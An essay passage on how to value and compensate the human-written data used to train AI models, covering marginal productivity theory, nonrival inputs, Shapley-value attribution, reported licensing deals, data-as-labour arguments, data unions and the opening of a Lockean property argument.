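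A company has a reason to pay roughly these amounts. It gains by hiring as long as another worker brings in more than the wage, so it stops when the two are equal. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, a history of the idea, gives the example of a field where one worker produces 10 units, two produce 18 and three produce 24. The third worker adds six units, so each worker earns six and the field's owner gets the remaining six. The first worker earns no more than the others despite adding 10, because the workers are interchangeable and any of them could have been first.

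The American economist John Bates Clark drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899). He wanted to separate what labour produces from what the land and tools around it produce, and argued that free competition does this by itself, tending to give "to every agent of production the amount of wealth which that agent creates".

If Clark was right that markets pay each input the value it creates, ablations and Shapley values are unnecessary. A developer's spending on staff and chips would already show how much value each created, and the people whose text it scraped without payment would have created none.

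But Clark said the law holds exactly only under perfectly free competition in a "static" economy, where the amounts of labour and capital are fixed, methods don't improve, companies don't consolidate and people's wants don't change. Clark conceded that real economies are never static and compared the law to the level surface of a stormy sea. AI development is among the least static industries.

An input's marginal product also depends on more than the input itself. If a fourth worker joins the field and adds only four units, everyone's wage falls to four, although the first three work exactly as before. HET Website explains that supply and demand determine wages and the number of workers together, so a low wage may only mean that many people are available. Whether anyone *deserves* their marginal product is a separate question.

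### When the payments add up

In Clark's theory, the payments must add up to the whole output. Philip Wicksteed, a British economist, proved in 1894 that they do under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The economist A. W. Flux noticed that this was a case of Euler's theorem, a much older result.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose that multiplying every input by λ multiplies output by λ^r:

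f(λK, λL) = λ^r × f(K, L)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and then setting λ to 1 gives

K × (marginal product of K) + L × (marginal product of L) = r × Y

The left side is the total paid to inputs when each receives its marginal product. If r is 1, this total equals output. If r is 0.9, it is 90% of output, and somebody keeps the rest. If r is 1.1, it is 110% of output, which the company can't pay. In a Cobb–Douglas function, r is the sum of the exponents.

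Wicksteed at first believed that constant returns held generally. Other economists objected, and Francis Edgeworth mocked the idea that "rational conduct is a homogeneous function". Wicksteed eventually withdrew the claim, but by then Léon Walras and Knut Wicksell had offered a better defence by arguing that competition pushes companies towards the size at which returns are constant.

In his version of the argument, Wicksell considers who would want to own the business. Under decreasing returns, the owner keeps a surplus after paying everyone else, so workers and investors all try to become owners and bid up one another's pay until the surplus disappears. Under increasing returns, the owner has to cover a shortfall, so everyone would rather be an employee. People are indifferent between owning the business and working for it only under constant returns.

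This argument is persuasive for farms, which eventually get too big to run well. It fails for businesses whose average cost keeps falling as they grow, and software is the standard example.

### Inputs that a company needs only once

Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, attributed the failure to nonrival inputs, which any number of people can use at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), he imagines a company whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If it also doubles the design work and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the total storage it produces triples.

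So production has constant returns to factories and workers alone, and increasing returns once the design counts as an input too. Paying the factories and workers their marginal product uses up all the output. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer* that if the people who produced the ideas are to get anything, at least one other input must get less than its marginal product.

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) extends the argument to data. A design is a set of instructions and data is raw material for producing them, but both are nonrival. Several developers can train on the same forum archive, and each can run its finished model on any number of chips.

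Adding data to the earlier function, with an exponent of 0.1, gives

Y = A × K^0.6 × L^0.4 × D^0.1

If output is $100 million, paying each input its marginal product would take $60 million for computing, $40 million for staff and $10 million for data, or 110% of output. The developer could pay nothing for data, which is roughly what it does when it scrapes. It could pay the full $10 million for data and leave $90 million for computing and staff. Or it could cut every payment by one eleventh, so that data gets about $9 million. Each input's marginal product is the same in all three cases, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

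The example also gives computing power and researchers too much. Once a model exists, serving twice as many customers takes roughly twice the chips and support staff, so serving has constant returns to scale. Paying for those chips and staff at their marginal product would use up all the revenue. Nothing would be left for the training text, the training run or the researchers who designed the model, because all three helped to make something the company needs only once. To recover the cost of research and training, a developer has to charge more than it costs to serve each customer, which it can do only if competition is imperfect.

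Jones and Tonetti ran into the same problem when they tried to put a competitive market for data into their model. If traders could buy and sell data at a market price, each would buy one copy and resell it any number of times. So they had to assume a single data broker, which the threat of new entrants keeps at zero profit.

Jones and Tonetti had little evidence to go on when they chose an exponent for data. The 2019 working version of their paper uses a benchmark of 0.06, which they worked out backwards from "a casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. Using 0.06 to estimate data's share of output would therefore be circular.

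Jones and Tonetti also estimated the exponent from image recognition, where errors fall as the number of training images rises. Five estimates ranged from 0.033 to 0.143 and averaged 0.082, which means doubling the images cuts errors by about 5.5%. The exponent for output depends on how output is related to errors. It is also 0.082 if output is proportional to one divided by the error rate, but 0.164 if output is proportional to the square of that. Jones and Tonetti had no way to choose between these, so they preferred the guess of 0.06. Their model is about data that customers generate by using a product, such as driving records, so 0.06 is not an estimate for articles or code.

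Payment rules can also change how much value there is to divide. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, welfare reaches 99.5% of the best possible level when consumers own their data and sell it widely, but only 92.5% when companies own it, because companies hold data back from competitors. If the law banned data sales, the figure would be about 40%. Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as illustrations, and the last one depends on their assumption that every company benefits from every other company's data.

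### Three indispensable inputs

Marginal products describe small changes, but people who ask what scraped data contributed usually mean all of the data. An old objection to Clark's theory was based on this difference. HET Website gives an example from Friedrich von Wieser in 1889, in which three units of an input produce 10 together, and each would produce three if used elsewhere. If one unit is removed, the other two produce six in total, a loss of four. If each of the three units receives four, the shares add up to 12, which is more than the 10 they produce together.

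Clark, Edgeworth and Alfred Marshall replied that the units were too large, and that the shares add up to the total when the units are very small. That is a good answer for workers on a large farm or pages in a web crawl, but it doesn't help with "all the text", "all the chips" and "all the researchers", because each of these is one large unit.

Suppose a model is worth 100 and would be worth nothing without data, computing power or researchers. Each of the three then has a removal value of 100, and the removal values add up to 300. The Shapley value instead averages what each input adds over every order in which the three could be added. Only the last input completes the model, so it is credited with the full 100. Each input is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the value.

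Now suppose the data belongs to eight groups, for instance news publishers, forum users and programmers. If the model needs all eight, there are ten indispensable parties. Each gets 10, so data as a whole gets 80.

If any one group's data is enough to complete the model, data gets almost nothing. A data group then completes the model only when computing power and staff are the first two parties to join. Ten parties can fill the first two places in 90 ways, and only two of those consist of computing power and staff. The eight data groups together therefore get 2/90 of the value, or about 2.2%. The same counting works when the model needs more than one group's data but not all eight.

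| Data groups the model needs | Removal value of one data group | All data | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 8 | 0 | 2.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Any 4 of 8 | 0 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Any 5 of 8 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All 8 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, a model without any data would be worth nothing, but data's share ranges from 2.2 to 80, depending on how far one group's data can replace another's.

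The real web probably falls in the middle. Most pages have substitutes, but some material, such as text in a language with few speakers, has no good replacement.

The table also favors computing and staff by treating each as a single party. Chips are at least as interchangeable as web pages. If eight suppliers could each provide all the computing, and the text came as one block, computing would get 2.2 in total and data 48.9. Electricity and the published science behind the transformer are also indispensable. Adding one of these to the original three parties would cut each of their shares from a third to a quarter.

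A claim that data created a third of a model's value means little without a list of the other parties and how replaceable each one is. Sometimes the list is obvious, as when ten companies negotiate a joint venture. But the people who wrote the web never organized themselves into groups, so there is no obvious way to list them as parties.

### Scarcity and rent

The way an input's income depends on its abundance is easier to see with another production function:

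Y = 2KD / (K + D)

K is computing power and D is data. The formula leaves out staff for simplicity. Both inputs are essential, since output is zero if either is zero. Doubling both doubles output, so if each input is paid its marginal product, the payments add up to exactly the total output. This ignores the nonrivalry of data. The table keeps computing power at 100 and increases data.

| Computing | Data | Output | Paid to computing | Paid to data |
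|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 900 | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 196 | 2 |

More data raises output, but data's total income falls from 50 to 2. Computing's income almost quadruples, although the amount of computing power hasn't changed. In the last row, computing receives 99% of the income, but this doesn't mean it created 99% of the output, because output would be zero without data.

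A Cobb–Douglas function would have given data the same percentage in every row. The two functions differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas and 0.5 here. When it is below 1, an input's share shrinks as that input becomes more abundant, so the choice of function can determine data's share before anyone looks at evidence.

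Economists use the word "rent" for the extra income that comes from scarcity. HET Website defines it as whatever an input earns above the amount needed to bring it into use. A worker who earns $7 an hour and could get $5 elsewhere receives $2 an hour in rent. Land with no other use would be available at any price, so everything it earns is rent.

Chip makers can capture much of the value while their factories are at full capacity. Suppose three developers could each make $10 billion from one more cluster of chips, and a cluster costs $3 billion to build. If chip makers can supply only two this year, the developers bid the price up to about $10 billion, of which $7 billion is rent. If competing chip makers could supply four, the price would fall towards $3 billion. The chips would do the same work with the same training text in either case, but income would move from the chip makers to the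 developers or their customers.

The size of a researcher's rent depends on which alternative job is used for comparison. Suppose a researcher earns $2 million at one developer and could earn $1.9 million at another. The first developer pays only $100,000 more than it must. But if the researcher's best job outside AI pays $300,000, then $1.7 million of the salary is rent from the point of view of the industry as a whole, and competition between developers drives it up. This doesn't mean the researcher's work is worth only $300,000, because the salary reflects both how useful the work is and how few people can do it.

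Scraped text, by contrast, already exists, costs next to nothing to copy, and much of it can substitute for other text. Developers also mostly take it without permission, which they can do because of law and technology more than because text is abundant. Romer distinguishes whether a good is rival, which is a technical fact, from whether its owner can keep others from using it, which depends partly on the legal system. A court ruling or an effective block on crawlers could suddenly make a forum's existing archive scarce to developers.

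The extra income wouldn't necessarily go to the writers either. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, which had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit controlled access to the archive. By Clark's reasoning, Reddit had created all of that value and its users none.

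Income is still useful evidence about what is scarce, and high rents encourage chip makers to build more factories and students to learn machine learning. But a low income doesn't show whether an input contributes little or contributes a lot and is easy to get.

### Attempts to measure the shares

Most researchers who fit production functions to AI development have left data out. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas function with computing power and the number of people in AI-related occupations as its inputs. Any effect of training data would be included in A, the productivity term, along with the effects of better algorithms and anything else the function omits.

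*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimated exponents for research on image classification, a field that has changed a great deal since. They were 0.11 to 0.14 for computing and 0.25 to 0.35 for human capital, a measure of researchers' number and skill. They sum to between 0.36 and 0.49, so by Euler's theorem, paying each input its marginal product would use up less than half of the output. However, the output here is performance at classifying images, which can't be paid out as wages.

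Even for computing and staff, where spending records exist, the elasticity of substitution is uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it from how AI companies divided their research budgets between 2014 and 2024 as the price of labour changed relative to computing. One specification gave 2.58, which would mean that companies can easily substitute one for the other. Another gave about −0.10, which is best read as roughly zero because a true elasticity can't be negative. An elasticity near zero would mean that companies need the two in nearly fixed proportions.

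*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) includes data among the inputs. It treats a scaling law as a production function in which data, training steps and model size produce the AI's ability to replace human work. In a small test in which the model sorted items into two classes, the elasticities were 0.010 for data, 0.046 for training steps and 0.046 for model size. If each input were paid its marginal product, data would receive 1% of the output and all three inputs together about 10%, leaving about 90% unassigned.

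The 1% is a marginal figure, so it doesn't apply to a model with no data. Separating data from training steps is still an improvement on the Chinchilla formula, where D is the number of tokens the model processes. Raising D means more text and more computing, and the formula can't show how much of the gain came from each.

Data, computing power and researchers are becoming harder to separate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assigns each research task to either human researchers or copies of an AI model, and counts the model's work as a contribution from the computing it runs on. This is sensible for predicting when AI can take over research, but the model learned to do research from papers, code and forum answers that people wrote. If a developer replaces half its researchers with such a model, this accounting moves credit from staff to computing and gives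 none of it to data.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, divide credit for a single picture among training images, base model, later training and prompts. They calculate a Shapley value at each stage of production, using software that scores how closely the pictures produced by each combination of contributors resemble the final one. They then reduce each contributor's credit, with larger reductions for earlier stages. With their settings, a contributor three stages back keeps about 80% of its credit, and one at the last stage before the picture keeps about 90%.

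They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, with three styles and ten training images for each. Since there was no correct answer to compare with, they asked 100 volunteers to rate the contributions. In one stage of the second test, where the developers of a combined model had blended three component models, the results were:

| Contributor | Method's share | Volunteers' share |
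|---|---|---|
| Work of choosing and combining the models | 64% | 62% |
| Base model for the historical style | 25% | 27% |
| Model of one man's face | 9% | 10% |
| Clay-animation model, barely visible in the picture | 1% | 1% |

The match is less impressive because Shi and colleagues had used volunteers' judgments to choose the method's settings. Even without that problem, agreement would still be limited evidence. The volunteers saw sample pictures from each contributor, and people may be good at judging whose style is visible in an image without knowing what the base model needed to draw a face at all. The artists and photographers whose work trained Stable Diffusion are not listed separately, and whatever they contributed counts as part of a base model.

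Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose adding data to the production function as a separate input, Y = f(K, L, D, A), but they deliberately don't choose a formula for f. They list what researchers would have to measure first. Nobody knows how easily computing or labour can replace data, or how this differs between, say, medical text and code. Researchers also don't know whether returns to data keep diminishing beyond the public web, or whether they differ for specialised material. Finally, researchers can't convert an elasticity for model performance into a share of income without a link from benchmark scores to revenue, which they don't have.

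*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds similar gaps on the computing side. Among other things, it recommends that developers publish how much they spend running models for different kinds of work, which would help show how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. For data, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas would want to see which datasets each company trained on, how well the resulting models performed and how much revenue they brought in, but no developer publishes all three.

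## What buyers pay for data, and why price depends on bargaining

Developers get most of their training text for free, but they also pay publishers, forums and picture libraries for data under contract. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas traced 78 deals for AI training data between 2020 and 2025 and listed the reported terms of 24. The table gives some of their figures, plus a 2026 deal reported in Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp*.

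| Material | Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a title |
| News | News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years |
| News | News Corp to Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| News and recipes | New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Forum posts | Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
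| Stock images | Freepik to unnamed AI companies, 2024 | 2–4 cents an image |
| Songs | Independent musicians to European AI companies, 2024 | €0.30–2.00 a track |
| Unpublished video | Individual creators to OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | $1–4 a minute |
| Patient records | Tempus, 2024 | $200 million for three years |

Most deals never become public, and the reported totals can include more than cash. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify that deal as exclusive and say exclusivity raised its price. But News Corp has since licensed its articles to Meta as well, so the exclusivity can't have covered all AI developers for the deal's full five years. Because text is nonrival, selling the same archive a second time costs News Corp almost nothing.

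Companies have disclosed even less about newer deals. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement but gives no price. People Inc., a magazine publisher, calls its own contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". It has said only that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in one quarter.

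Even a published price rarely covers training alone. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) says that OpenAI may also show News Corp's articles in answers to users, and that News Corp will share journalistic expertise. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta can retrieve new stories for its users as well as train on News Corp's archives.

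Fresh articles seem to be replacing archives as the main thing for sale. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) interviews Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real decline may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that Yahoo has joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their articles. Such payments are of little help in estimating what an article was worth in pretraining.

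The money also often goes to someone other than the writer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven of the 24 deals as paying the people who made the material and say that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. But their own list gives a plain "no" for only nine deals and marks several others "unclear" or "partial". One of the 24 is Salesforce's purchase of an entire software company rather than a licence. Still, the nine deals marked "no" include News Corp's and Reddit's.

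### What $5,000 for a book means

HarperCollins's price is the easiest to compare with the cost of the labour, because it is set per title and the contract is for training. For a 70,000-word book, $5,000 is about 7 cents a word. Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low labour estimate is 0.2 cents a word, or $150 for the book. The licence fee is about 33 times that estimate, and the author's half is about 17 times.

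The $5,000 licence fee wasn't based on the hours spent writing the book, and it may not cover them. If the author spent 1,000 hours on the book, $2,500 comes to $2.50 an hour, less than the $3.85 wage in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate. At the 80 cents a word that Britannica's 15th edition cost, the book would cost $56,000. But the author may also have earned royalties from readers, and can license the book to other developers.

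Applying the price to a whole training set would also be a mistake. Ten trillion words at about 7 cents each would cost $714 billion, about 21 times OpenAI's total spending in 2025. A developer can afford 7 cents a word for a selection of good non-fiction only because it pays nothing for most of the rest.

Prices in other media don't reflect the work involved any better. Freepik's price of 2–4 cents an image is the same whether the image is a five-second snapshot or a drawing that took ten hours. A three-minute song earned a musician at most €2 in the deals above, while three minutes of unpublished video earned $3 to $12. Songs surely take at least as much effort as leftover footage. The video probably earned more because few people were selling unpublished video, and video developers badly wanted some that their competitors hadn't already scraped.

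### How a bargain sets the price

The lowest price the owner of an existing archive will accept is the cost of handing over the files plus any other losses from the sale, such as losing readers who start asking a chatbot for the news. This price is usually low. Kelly calls licence fees "gravy" because the publisher has already paid to produce the articles.

The developer has a highest acceptable price:

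highest price = the smallest of (what the archive adds to profit, cost of a substitute, expected cost of using the archive without permission)

The first two terms already limited how much a developer could save by scraping for free, and the third accounts for the law. If the highest price the buyer would pay is above the lowest the seller would accept, they can agree on any price in between.

Suppose an archive would add $40 million to a developer's profit, and its owner won't sell for less than $2 million. A similar archive costs $15 million. If the developer scrapes the first archive instead of buying it, a court might order it to pay $100 million. In the table, the two sides are assumed to split the gain from a deal evenly.

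| Situation | Developer's highest price | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping is legal and easy | $0 | No deal |
| 10% chance of the court award | $10 million | $6 million |
| 50% chance of the court award | $15 million | $8.5 million |
| 50% chance, and nobody sells a similar archive | $40 million | $21 million |

The archive would improve the model by the same amount in every row, but its price ranges from nothing to $21 million depending on how a judge might rule and what other publishers are selling.

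Real negotiations are messier, but publishers behave as if they see bargaining this way. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). More than 40 publishers, including the New York Times and The Economist, have joined SPUR, a coalition that is writing standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Standards don't set a joint price, but if members stopped undercutting one another, developers would move towards the last row of the table.

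Anthropic is a good test of the idea that developers pay for data they can't easily take, because it long refused to pay news publishers. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, says that as recently as August the company believed its use of their articles was covered by fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It had paid book authors and publishers, but to settle a lawsuit. Its first news licence, in November 2026, was with the Associated Press for live polling data on election night. Anthropic couldn't have scraped that data years earlier, because it didn't exist yet. One deal with secret terms is thin evidence, but it fits the idea.

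Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer can't judge data without examining it, and that anyone who examines data can copy it. This is a bigger problem for small sellers, because a stranger with a folder of essays doesn't have a well-known publisher's reputation to rely on. Small sellers also face the cost of a contract. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to draw one up, no one will write one for the retired engineer's leap-year answer alone, whether the answer is worth one cent or $500 to the developer.

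### Text that developers order

Developers do pay individuals well for some writing. Mercor connects AI companies with specialists who write problems, solutions and assessments for the later stages of training. Its annualized revenue was about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of companies that supply human data, including Mercor and Scale AI. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for six leading models.

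That comparison makes human data look more expensive than it is. The suppliers have other customers, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If that share held for all six developers, the suppliers' revenues would be about 30% of the developers' spending on research computing. At Z.ai, annotation cost about a tenth as much as computing. These are still large sums compared with what developers pay for scraped text.

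Zhu and Kang also describe SkyRL-SQL, a project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Its 600 training examples would have cost about $60,000 at an assumed $100 each, compared with the $360 spent on computing. If each example were 500 words long, $100 would be 20 cents a word, about 100 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate.

An expert who hasn't yet written anything can refuse to start, so the developer has to pay enough to make the work worthwhile. The forum user did the work years ago and can't bargain by refusing to do it. We therefore can't conclude from prices that the expert's words are worth 100 times as much as the forum user's, or that scraped text is nearly worthless because developers pay nothing for it.

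The expert examples also depend on the free text. Six hundred examples would be far too few to teach an untrained model English, let alone how to query a database. They helped because the model had already learned both from a huge amount of other people's writing. The price of the examples covers only the last improvement, and the text behind the earlier ones was mostly free.

Developers evidently still have plenty of use for human writing that isn't already on the web, since they pay experts to produce it. This counts against explaining the zero price by a lack of demand. The market for expert data also gives a realistic idea of what skilled people charge, which supports the higher replacement-cost estimates over the $21 billion one.

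### Data as labour

Some economists think the zero price is a sign that the market has failed. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies treat user data as capital they created by watching people, and ignore the users' part in producing it. Its co-authors include the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had suggested the idea in a 2013 book, and the economist Glen Weyl. In an essay on the paper, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl compare data to free land that technology companies can sweep up. Their examples of unpaid work include tagging a friend in a photograph, telling a voice assistant to skip a song, and reviewing a barber.

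They blame monopsony, in which one buyer, or a few, can hold down the price paid to sellers by buying less than competing buyers would. Suppose every worker in a town produces $20 worth of goods an hour. The first would work for $10 an hour, the second for $12, the third for $14 and so on, and everyone must get the same wage. Competing employers would bid the wage up to $20 and hire six people. A single employer would hire three and pay each $14. To hire a fourth, it would have to pay $16 and give the other three a $2 raise, so it would spend an extra $22 an hour to gain $20.

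In an extract from their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl suggest that monopsony may let companies such as Facebook and Google pay users nothing for their data beyond free services. If so, the companies would also be getting less data, and worse data, than if they paid money for it. Lanier and Weyl's essay mentions supporting evidence from inside Microsoft but gives no figures.

The argument fits platforms fairly well, because a person whose friends are all on Facebook can't easily take their data elsewhere. It fits scraped text much less well. Competition between employers raises wages because two of them can't use the same hour of someone's work, but any number of developers can scrape the engineer's forum answer, so the price stays at zero however many buyers there are. According to Ehsan, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity had all signed deals with publishers,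 so sellers who can withhold their work have several possible customers, but none of those companies needs to ask the engineer before using the answer.

The argument about incentives partly applies here. Paying the engineer now can't improve an answer from 2015, but it might persuade someone to write new ones, especially if people stop visiting forums because a chatbot has already learned the answers.

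### Data as capital

The opposing view is that data is capital because a company invested in making it. People click and scroll whether or not anyone keeps a record. The company pays for the servers, designs the page and turns the records into usable data, and it would collect less if it couldn't keep the returns. National accounting reflects this view when it values data at what the company spent on it.

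This is a reasonable account of a click log, which wouldn't exist without the company's recording software, but a poor account of a scraped article, which was finished and had readers before the crawler arrived. A developer that filters a web crawl adds something, but it doesn't produce the articles.

For written work, the capital view may even support paying publishers. A newspaper's archive comes from decades of spending on reporters, and licence fees can be a return on that investment. This would justify paying News Corp instead of its journalists. It gives no reason to pay the engineer, who invested two hours and has no archive.

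### Two ideas of labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2026), a language model's Progress wiki entry on the 2018 paper, quotes the philosopher Julian Jonker on why a single user has "no credible threat of exit". Jonker's 2025 work on the question distinguishes two easily confused ideas. In the everyday sense, labour is an activity that takes effort and matters enough for other people to respect the time it takes, and perhaps to pay for it. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the university, but few people would say the professor is also working for the search company, even though the company learns from the query.

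The other idea is about bargaining power. Most people have to sell their labour to live, an employer can usually do without any one worker more easily than that worker can do without a wage, and contracts leave a lot to the employer's discretion. Labour law exists largely because of this imbalance. Jonker argues that internet users are in a similar position, because nearly all of them hand over data, no platform needs any particular user, and the terms let platforms reuse the data in ways nobody foresaw. On this view, users could deserve something like a union even if clicking takes no effort.

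Written work does much better than clicks on the everyday test. Almost anyone would call the engineer's two hours of explaining something difficult work. The result on the bargaining test is mixed. No developer needs that particular answer, and the engineer couldn't have foreseen the use. But the engineer doesn't depend on forum answers for a living, while an illustrator whose pictures trained an image model may now be competing with it for commissions. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) includes both replaceability and overlap with a person's livelihood among the ways such work varies. It defines data labour as any activity that produces "digital records useful for capital generation". That definition covers web articles, artworks and accidental clicks alike, so it can't by itself settle who should be paid.

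Kim and Vincent (2026), in *Are We Horses?*, ask whether people who use platforms are more like workers or like horses that leave manure behind. They suggest that scrolling, clicking and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots can be a "thin form of labor", and that fair terms matter more than who owns the data. In the university's press release, *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, Miller describes users' data as the essential labour that fuels AI. The paper's abstract is more modest and describes the aim as inviting discussion.

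The horse comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because by-products can have a price. A stable owner who can lock the gate can sell manure to gardeners, but if the gate is open, they will take it for free. Whether the horse made an effort makes no difference. Unlike manure, an article is something its producer meant to make, but its usefulness for training is still a by-product of writing for readers, and it will earn money only for someone who controls access to the article.

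### Can anyone withdraw their data?

Two objections to paying people for data are that one person's data is worth almost nothing and that nobody can credibly threaten to withhold it.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) showed how the price of data can collapse even when people value their privacy. Suppose Ana and Ben behave so similarly that a platform can learn everything about both from either one. Each values their privacy at $4. If Ben sells his data, Ana has no privacy left to protect, so she would accept a cent for hers. Ben can reason the same way about Ana. The platform can then buy both sets of data for about two cents, although Ana and Ben together lose $8 worth of privacy.

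Their model is about personal data, but something similar can happen to publishers. Suppose two newspapers cover the same events, and one licenses its articles to a chatbot. The other newspaper's readers may start using the chatbot too, so it suffers much of the harm from licensing whether or not it signs. It may then accept a low offer because refusing no longer protects its readership. Because each newspaper fears that the other will sign first, both are more likely to accept a low price.

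The reply is that these prices are low only because people sell separately. Posner and Weyl propose a data union, which would sign up members, negotiate for all of them and call strikes. Members might reach Facebook only through the union's software, so the union could shut off access during a strike. Facebook would lose advertising revenue as well as data, because the people who supply its data also see its ads. Social Europe's *Can data-labour unions break the monopoly capture of data?* quotes the 2018 paper's claim that such a union "could credibly call a powerful strike".

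A union can change the price of data without changing the data itself. Suppose a model needs text from any five of eight interchangeable groups. If one, two or three groups strike, the developer uses five of the others and pays the strikers nothing. If four strike together, the developer can't build the model without them, which gives them strong bargaining power.

The same example shows why a strike is hard to keep going. The developer needs only one of the four striking groups to give in, and can offer a bonus to the first group that comes back. Posner and Weyl admit that the technical details "would be complex", but say they can imagine a range of approaches. The economist David Levine replied "If only" in a 2020 review.

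Simulations give some idea of how many people a data strike would need. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) removed users' data from a recommender system. With a moderate-sized dataset, a strike by about 30% of users removed roughly half the benefit of personalisation. Larger datasets weakened the strike, because the remaining users' data could replace more of what was missing. This suggests that a strike would be less effective against pretraining, which uses some of the largest datasets in existence.

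Vincent's *Back to the basics of data leverage* (2026) accepts that harming a model's general abilities this way is harder than ever, but argues that small groups still have power over specialised tasks. A developer that wants its model to do an obscure task well may find only ten people who can write good examples or check the answers. Withholding test questions would also give them leverage, because the developer needs those questions to find out whether the model works. Mercor's revenue suggests that buyers pay for this kind of knowledge even without a strike.

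A bigger obstacle for published writing is that developers already have copies. A user who leaves Facebook stops producing new data immediately, but writers who strike tomorrow can't take back what a crawler collected in 2020. Without a legal right to have copies deleted and models retrained, they can withhold only what they haven't yet published. New work may be quite valuable for news or for documentation of new software, and Kelly's list suggests that contracts are already moving towards fresh material. But withholding new work gives no bargaining power to the engineer, who stopped posting years ago, or to writers who have died.

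A strike by forum users would also harm the forum before it harmed AI developers. Li and colleagues note that Reddit's volunteer moderators have bargained collectively with Reddit for better moderation tools. But Reddit signs the contracts with developers, so users who wanted a share of its licence fees would have to negotiate with Reddit rather than Google.

Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde get 25% of its revenue from AI licences, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage. Theirs is an ordinary union dealing with an employer, and data unions have so far mostly only promised similar gains. The union changed how Le Monde divides the money, but there is no evidence that it made OpenAI pay more.

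If a strike raised the price, that would show that the strikers had power, but not that the old price was unfair. Calling someone underpaid requires some idea of what they should have been paid. In the town with a single employer, that benchmark is the competitive wage of $20, but scraped text has no equivalent. If many pages can do the same job and their owners compete, the price falls towards the cost of sending a copy, which is close to zero. If a page is unique, its owner is the only seller, and the price depends on how hard the two sides bargain. The case for paying the engineer therefore needs a basis other than the market price.

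## Do individual creators have a claim? Property, free-riding and unjust enrichment

If an argument for paying the retired engineer doesn't rely on prices, it has to start from the work or from how the developer obtained it. The oldest such argument is that people own what they make.

### Locke's argument and the tomato juice

The English philosopher John Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own land or food that had once belonged to everybody. His argument, from the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), runs roughly as follows:

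1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on an unowned thing mixes that labour with it.
3. The worker leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
4. So the thing becomes the worker's property.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked why mixing your labour with something should make you its owner. Suppose someone pours a can of their own tomato juice into the sea, and it spreads evenly through the water. Do they own the sea, or have they wasted the juice? Nozick also pointed out that if labour creates ownership because it makes things more valuable, this would seem to justify owning only the added value.

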